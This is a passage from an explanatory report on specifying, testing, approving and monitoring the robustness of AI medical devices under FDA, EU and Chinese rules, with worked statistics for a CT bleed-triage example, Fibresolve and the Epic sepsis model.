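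Commentators disagree about whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps manufacturers obtain clearance and has campaigned for this change, argues that monitoring can catch failures no earlier study could predict. Lenz points out that FDA has offered similar flexibility before but has been reluctant to use it. Under this approach, patients bear the risk until someone notices a fault. On the earlier figures, the weak performance on the new scanner causes 0.6 extra harms a year per hospital. If 500 hospitals had such a scanner and monitoring took three months to reveal the problem, about 75 more patients would be harmed in the meantime. Monitoring is a better substitute for tests of rare, unpredictable failures than for a noise test that a manufacturer can run in a day.

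Generative devices also make tracing harder, because the manufacturer often buys the underlying model and may know little about its training data. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for manufacturers to refer to in their applications. According to Innolitics, these files might include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and results for subgroups. Covington stresses that the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

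### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

Under the EU's binding Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Annex I requires software to be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Manufacturers must develop it according to the state of the art, including verification and validation. They must also specify and justify the level of clinical evidence they consider necessary. The regulation doesn't treat robustness as a separate requirement for learned models.

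The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

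Article 15 is vague by itself, but Articles 9 and 13 make it more useful. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the tested level of robustness that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The result is something close to the requirement for the example device, which has a metric, a limit and a list of variations, though the law lets the manufacturer choose the limit.

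The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), adopted on 8 July 2026 and, according to Cooley, in force from 27 July. The amendment postponed the duties by 12 months for AI in regulated products and by 16 months for other listed uses, according to an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For medical devices, the duties now start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

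The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that machinery makers would no longer face overlapping safety rules. Medical devices are still subject to both device law and the AI Act, but the amendment provides a mechanism for handling the overlap. The original Act already lets manufacturers combine the two sets of tests and documents, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its ordinary assessment. A single trace matrix could therefore serve both laws, with one column listing the article that each requirement helps to satisfy.

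Manufacturers also need standards that specify how to determine what is "appropriate". If a manufacturer follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially listed for a law, authorities presume that the manufacturer complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing one on accuracy and robustness, the draft prEN 18229-2. It was unfinished when the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and late standards were one of the main reasons the Commission did so. Until such a standard is listed, manufacturers have to defend their own interpretation of Article 15.

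### China's guideline

China's Center for Medical Device Evaluation, which reviews applications for the national regulator, published a guideline on AI devices in March 2022. The guideline is advice to applicants and reviewers. It recommends a report on the algorithm's requirements, risks, data, training and testing. Performance tests should consider robustness, repeatability and false results. Where necessary, applicants should add stress tests with rare or unusual real cases, and adversarial tests.

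Under the guideline, the report should include a traceability analysis that links the algorithm's requirements, design, source code, tests and risk management. For a learned model, the only source code to link to is the program that runs the network. The guideline sets no general limit on how much performance may drop.

### The second edition of IEC 62304

Sources disagree about when the next edition of IEC 62304 will appear. The software company Critical Software says the final draft stage began on 22 May 2026 and expects publication in late 2026 or 2027. But *IEC 62304 ED2*, a copy of IEC's own project record on the site of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), showed the project at an early stage, with a committee draft due on 29 May 2026. Member countries normally comment and vote on another version between the committee draft and the final draft.

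The Johner Institute supports the slower timetable. In July 2026 it considered publication in 2029 more realistic than IEC's forecast of October 2028, and didn't expect a final draft before 2028. It reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on a 2025 committee draft and was about to issue a second draft. IntuitionLabs, citing the German association VDE, gives a similar account and says the next committee draft is due in August 2026. The 2006 version, with its 2015 amendment, therefore remains the one to use. The EU hasn't harmonised it under the Medical Device Regulation, but the Johner Institute regards it as the state of the art, which the regulation requires manufacturers to follow.

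The new edition of IEC 62304 is unlikely to settle how to specify robustness. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software* includes health software with machine learning, but it excludes data quality and the validation of AI's "emergent characteristics or functionality". Conventional software rules don't cover these parts of a learned model. According to IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. Manufacturers will have to rely on other documents to specify robustness, such as ISO/TS 24971-2 for the risk analysis.

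### What public approval documents disclose

Outsiders can rarely check how a manufacturer tested robustness, because most of the evidence is confidential, but FDA publishes summaries of many of its decisions. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the summaries for 130 devices that FDA had allowed onto the market. Manufacturers had evaluated 126 of the devices only with retrospective studies, and the summaries for 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site.

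*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Only 145 of those 505 gave results by sex, and 117 considered age groups.

These figures concern sites and patient groups, so they are only indirect evidence of how devices handle noise, slice thickness or other changes in the input. An omission from a summary also doesn't prove the manufacturer skipped the test. But a hospital that wants to know whether a device tolerates its scanner settings often can't find out from public documents. FDA's 2025 draft includes an example of a "model card", a short public description of a model and its performance, but doesn't require one. The EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest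 risk class, which leaves out much diagnostic software.

### Fixed or device-specific thresholds

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that manufacturers have an incentive to choose thresholds their devices can meet. A common threshold would also let reviewers and hospitals compare devices, and a small company would know its target before spending money on a study. Innolitics argues similarly for shared benchmarks instead of a separate test set for each manufacturer.

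Some devices already face something like a fixed threshold. Public summaries of American programs that triage scans for bleeding commonly report a performance goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. But this goal is a minimum for overall performance and doesn't limit how much performance can drop under a particular variation. If noise lowered the example device's sensitivity from 95% to 85%, the device would miss three times as many bleeds but could still meet the goal in a large enough test.

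A fixed limit on the loss itself would be hard to justify for all devices. The limit of 5 points for the example device assumes that 4% of missed flags lead to harm, because a radiologist still reads every scan. Suppose that a similar program sends patients home without a reading and half of its misses lead to harm. With the same allowance of 0.2 extra harms a year, the largest permissible loss is

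0.2 / (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.004

or 0.4 points. A common limit of 5 points would be far too loose for this program, while a limit of 0.4 points would keep useful triage devices off the market.

FDA's discussion paper raises a third possibility, comparing a device with clinicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the paper as suggesting a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". This avoids an arbitrary number, but the result depends on which clinicians take part and whether they are specialists. To assess robustness, the comparison would also have to include difficult inputs, because a device could match the median radiologist on clear scans and do much worse on noisy ones.

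Standardising everything except the tolerance is probably the most workable arrangement. For each type of device, a regulator or standards body could specify the variations to test, the minimum ranges, the metric and the confidence level. It could also set a minimum sensitivity. The manufacturer would then derive its tolerance from the harm analysis and publish it with the result. Hospitals could compare devices, and a manufacturer with an unusually generous tolerance would have to explain it.

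### What approval establishes

Approval means a manufacturer has met the legal conditions for selling a device for a stated intended use. In the United States, the FDA can clear an AI-enabled device as substantially equivalent to an older one without AI if, among other conditions, the new device doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This comparison doesn't require proof that the older device was robust.

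A European certificate means that a notified body has assessed the manufacturer's quality system and found that the evidence it examined met legal requirements. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the notified body reviews the technical documentation of only a representative sample, so a particular program may be sold without a detailed review of its file.

Neither kind of approval guarantees the same performance in every hospital. Medical Device Network reports FDA's view that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks give a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions. Approval covers the version the manufacturer submitted and any changes the regulator agreed to in advance, for example through a predetermined change control plan.

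Before buying the example device, a hospital should therefore ask the manufacturer for the device's robustness requirements and the test results for the hospital's own scanner types and settings. If the manufacturer has no such results, the hospital can run the device on stored scans that its radiologists have already read. To check the minimum sensitivity of 0.90, it would again need scans showing about 180 bleeds for each scanner type.

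## Keeping the evidence valid after the model or its setting changes

Approval applies to one version of a device used under stated conditions, and either can change within months. The manufacturer may retrain the model, a hospital may replace a scanner, or a supplier may alter a general-purpose model inside the device. Each change invalidates different evidence. Suppose the team has trained model 2.4 to fix the failure in test T3, and the example device now runs this model, which has passed every row of the trace matrix.

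| Change | What no longer holds | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the model | Test results T1 to T4 and any robustness proofs | The harm analysis, the requirements, and T5 if the slice-counting code is the same |
| A hospital gets a new type of scanner | The assumptions that the tests cover the scanners in use and that the simulated noise resembles theirs | T1 to T4 for the old scanners |
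| A supplier alters an underlying model | Every result that depends on its answers | The requirements and the tests of ordinary code |

Retraining is easy to notice because it changes the parameter file's fingerprint. When a hospital buys a scanner, nothing in the manufacturer's file changes, so every row of the matrix still ends in "passed" even though an assumption behind it is now false. The example device doesn't contain a supplier's model, but chatbots and report-writing assistants often do. If the supplier keeps the parameters on its own servers, the manufacturer can't calculate a fingerprint.

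Test results for one trained model also don't carry over to a model retrained with the same procedure. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points this out and proposes publishing how often a training procedure produces models that miss the acceptance criteria. A team would need 59 training runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). This evidence would help in planning updates, but the version on sale would still need its own tests.

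### FDA's predetermined change control plan

An American manufacturer normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews planned changes together with the original device, and the manufacturer can later make them without a new application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

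In the December 2024 text, FDA divides a plan into three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version. Retraining on new data and adding makes of scanner can both qualify, but the device must keep its intended use.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with acceptance criteria set in advance. A traceability table can link each change to its methods.
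- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. If the manufacturer compared it only with the previous version, small losses could add up unnoticed. Five updates that each lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity would take the example device from 0.95 to 0.85.

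A manufacturer can't release a version that fails its criteria unless an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Departing from the protocol is not acceptable, even if the results are good. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, the maker of ventilator software has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new application.

Another hypothetical case, similar to the example device, is software that moves chest X-rays up the reading list if they seem to show a misplaced feeding tube. Its plan allows retraining and additional X-ray machines. The manufacturer can add a machine once the software's performance on it is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. The plan doesn't allow the manufacturer to add detection of a collapsed lung, even if that detection is just as accurate.

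The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined at the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add change control plans to European device law as well, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* cautions that these plans only help with changes a manufacturer can anticipate. New scanners are a good candidate because a manufacturer can be sure that hospitals will buy them, even though it can't know which ones.

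### Turning robustness requirements into a release test

For the example device, the plan could allow retraining to support more types of CT scanner. Each new version would then have to pass these tests:

| Test | Limit, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Each variation, such as noise or thick slices | Sensitivity falls by at most 0.05, and at most 2% of answers change |
| Each scanner type, old and new | Sensitivity is at least 0.90 |
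| Comparison with the original version | Sensitivity is at most 0.02 lower |
| Comparison with the last version | Sensitivity is at most 0.02 lower |
| False flags, compared with the original version | Specificity is at most 0.02 lower |

The first two rows are the existing robustness requirements, and the others are *regression tests*, which check that an update has not made something worse. The 0.02 limit needs justification from the harm analysis, because at a hospital with 500 bleeds a year it allows up to ten more missed flags and 0.4 more harms annually.

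Neither kind of test can replace the other. A retrained model can pass the noise test even if it has become worse on every scan, clean or noisy, and it can pass the regression tests even if it is as bad on thick slices as its predecessor.

### A change made under an approved plan

Fibresolve is a program that uses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for its maker, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses age, sex and the result of a breathing test.

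The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and to be less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Both versions processed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, a difference of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1). Specificity rose by 1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7). Version 2 therefore passed easily, although the study doesn't show that it is better than version 1.

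The 10-point margin is generous, because a fall in sensitivity from 41% to 31% would lose about a quarter of the cases that version 1 finds. The manufacturer based the margin on the lower confidence limit of version 1's sensitivity, which was 31.0%, so a smaller study would have given a wider margin. A tolerance based on harm to patients wouldn't depend on the size of the original study.

The study also shows how comparing versions can miss a weakness they share. Version 2 found 23 of 40 cases (57.5%) on thin-slice diagnostic scans, which leaves only 14 of 43 (33%) on the remaining scans, where version 1 found 12 (28%). The study nevertheless describes performance as broadly consistent across slice-thickness groups. The remaining scans include thick slices and scans that weren't made specifically to examine lung disease, and they come from different patients, so slice thickness may not be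 the only cause of the gap. A minimum sensitivity for each type of scan would have drawn attention to it.

### Why a test set wears out

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list as a limitation that they reused the 300 patients from version 1's main study. Reusing a test set once for a direct comparison does little damage, but the evidence weakens if a manufacturer reuses the same set for every update.

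One reason is that choosing the best of several versions by their scores on the same test set tends to overstate its performance. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.90, and tests them all on the same 300 bleeds. Chance moves each score by about 0.017 in either direction. If the scores vary independently, the best will average about 0.93, with a lower confidence limit of about 0.91, so that version would appear to exceed 0.90. Real versions of one model make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it grows if developers study the missed scans and adjust the next version to catch them.

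Testing every version on the same sample also exposes them all to the same sampling error. If the 300 bleeds happen to be easier than average, every version looks too good, so ten passes on them are much weaker evidence than passes on ten separate sets. The sample also becomes outdated. Fibresolve's test patients entered the registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so their data can't show how version 2 handles scanners sold since then.

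FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about the data. A manufacturer can have someone outside the development team hold the scans and report only "passed" or "failed". Ten reports can lead developers to at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different versions, however they respond to each report. Testing each version at an error rate of 5% divided by 1,023 therefore keeps the chance of ever passing a version that exceeds the limit below 5%. If the observed loss is 2 points and the answer changes on 4% of bleeds, meeting the 5-point limit takes about 120 bleeds for one use of the scans and about 670 for ten. The manufacturer still has to replace old scans as equipment changes, and the calculation no longer holds if anyone shows the developers which bleeds the model missed.

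### A new scanner for the example device

Suppose a hospital buys a scanner from a maker whose equipment the team has never tested. The new scanner will take 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 scans a year, including 100 with a bleed.

The team first checks the operating domain. The patients and purpose are the same, but the scanner isn't on the list of tested scanners, so the device shows "Cannot assess" for its scans. An engineer also checks whether the scanner's usual dose and slice thickness are within the ranges in the requirements.

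Next, the team identifies the affected rows. R4 sets a minimum sensitivity for every scanner type, so it needs new data. The team also needs to repeat the tests for noise, thick slices and their combination, because scanner makers process images differently. For R5, the team only has to confirm that the slice counter can read the new scanner's files.

The test for R4 needs about 180 bleeds, which would take this hospital almost two years to collect. Ten hospitals with the same scanner could supply them in a little over two months. During that time the model runs silently, and nobody sees its flags. The team sets the decision rule beforehand:

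| Missed bleeds out of 180 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Release for this scanner if the other rows pass |
| 12 to 18 | Keep the restriction and collect more scans under a rule set in advance |
| 19 or more | Keep the restriction and retrain |

In the earlier harm calculation, a sensitivity of 0.80 on the new scanner meant 36 missed bleeds, so the team has to retrain the model. Keeping the restriction in the meantime has a drawback, because by the same calculation even the imperfect model would prevent most of the harm from late readings, provided that radiologists don't treat unflagged scans as less urgent. But releasing a version that has failed would break the manufacturer's own plan. Until a retrained version is ready, it is safer for radiologists to read this scanner's scans promptly, since there are only five or six a day.

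For version 2.5, the team adds at least 300 bleeds from the new scanner to the training data and keeps the 180 test bleeds separate. The new version then has to pass the whole release test, including on scans from the old scanners, because training a model on scans from one scanner can make it worse on another. If that happens, the manufacturer could offer 2.5 only to hospitals with the new scanner. FDA allows plans to include such local versions, but each version needs its own evidence and monitoring.

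### When a supplier changes the underlying model

Covington reports that FDA is asking which contracts and technical controls would help manufacturers detect updates to another company's language model when their device is built on it. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. It has also proposed repeating a performance test every night in case the supplier changes the model without notice.

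A nightly test has to allow for normal variation in the device's answers. Suppose the device answers 500 stored questions each night, and 2% of the answers normally differ in substance from the reference set. An alarm set to go off at 20 or more differences would give a false alarm about once a year. If an update raised the rate to 6%, the alarm would have about a 98% chance of going off on the first night. The same questions can be reused because the aim is to detect a change, as long as nobody adjusts the device to them. The alarm doesn't show whether the new answers are worse, so the manufacturer has to repeat the tests that supported approval.

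Language models may also help choose the updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA hasn't said what evidence is needed for a change selected by a language model acting as judge, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation. This seems sensible, because the judge's scores aren't independent evidence for an update they were used to select.

### Checking inputs while the device is running

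A manufacturer may not hear about a new scanner, so the device itself should check its inputs. The simplest checks use information in the scan file, such as the scanner type, slice thickness and number of slices. Fibresolve similarly checks its clinical inputs and, if the breathing test or another value is missing, switches to version 1, which needs only the scan. It switched for 29 of the 300 patients.

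File information won't reveal an unusual implant or a scanner fault. To catch these, a program can measure how far a scan's features lie from those of the training scans and reject the scan if the distance exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the program rejects more unfamiliar scans but also more familiar ones.

False alarms can easily outweigh the check's benefit. Suppose 1% of the hospital's 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the check detects 80% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It catches 80 unfamiliar scans, about four of which show a bleed. It also rejects 495 familiar scans, including about 25 with a bleed, 24 of which the model would have flagged. Unless radiologists read rejected scans promptly, the check does more harm than good. The team should set a limit on false alarms first, then measure detection separately for each kind of unfamiliar input, because a check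 that detects metal implants may miss a subtle change in image processing.

### Monitoring with late or missing diagnoses

A gradual decline in a model's performance can go unreported even when it harms patients. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, points out that FDA's adverse event database can't capture such a decline because it isn't a reportable event. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that repeated local monitoring should be central to managing these devices.

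The example device is relatively easy to monitor because a radiologist reads every scan. The hospital could raise an alarm if the device misses four or more bleeds in a batch of 28 consecutive bleeds. Each batch would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is 0.95, and about an 84% chance of a correct alarm if it is 0.80. Collecting 28 bleeds from the new scanner would take about three and a half months. This monitoring would not detect bleeds that both the radiologist and the device miss.

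Fibresolve's users wait much longer to learn the correct diagnosis. In its test cohort, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so a similar alarm would come about seven months later.

Monitoring the share of scans that the device flags requires no diagnoses, but it detects a rise in false flags much more easily than a fall in sensitivity. If specificity on the new scanner fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the share of flagged scans would rise from 14% to 24%, and about 100 scans would probably be enough to detect the change. But if sensitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the share would fall only from 14.25% to 13.5%. Detecting that reliably would take about 13,000 scans, or more than six years on this scanner.

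The hospital never receives a diagnosis for some scans. If patients with unflagged scans go home without a radiologist's reading, the hospital may learn only about the program's false flags. To estimate how many bleeds the program misses, radiologists would have to read a random sample of the unflagged scans. A sample of 300 from the new scanner would contain, on average, three or four missed bleeds at a sensitivity of 0.80 and about one at 0.95. A sample that small can't reliably distinguish the two sensitivities, and reading all 1,730 unflagged scans from a year would take about 87 hours.

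### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse in one hospital system than its developer, Epic, had reported. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

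The study doesn't show that the model declined over time, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Testing against a requirement like R4, which sets a minimum sensitivity for every hospital, would still have caught the problem. With a minimum of 60%, about 30 sepsis cases would probably have been enough to show that the model failed, and this hospital system had about eight a day. Writing the requirement would have meant defining sepsis first, which might also have exposed any disagreement over the definition.

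The pandemic then changed the patient population. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al.) reports that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were probably sicker. A limit on the daily alert rate, such as 15%, would have prompted a review within days without waiting for any diagnoses, but it would not have revealed the missed cases at Michigan.
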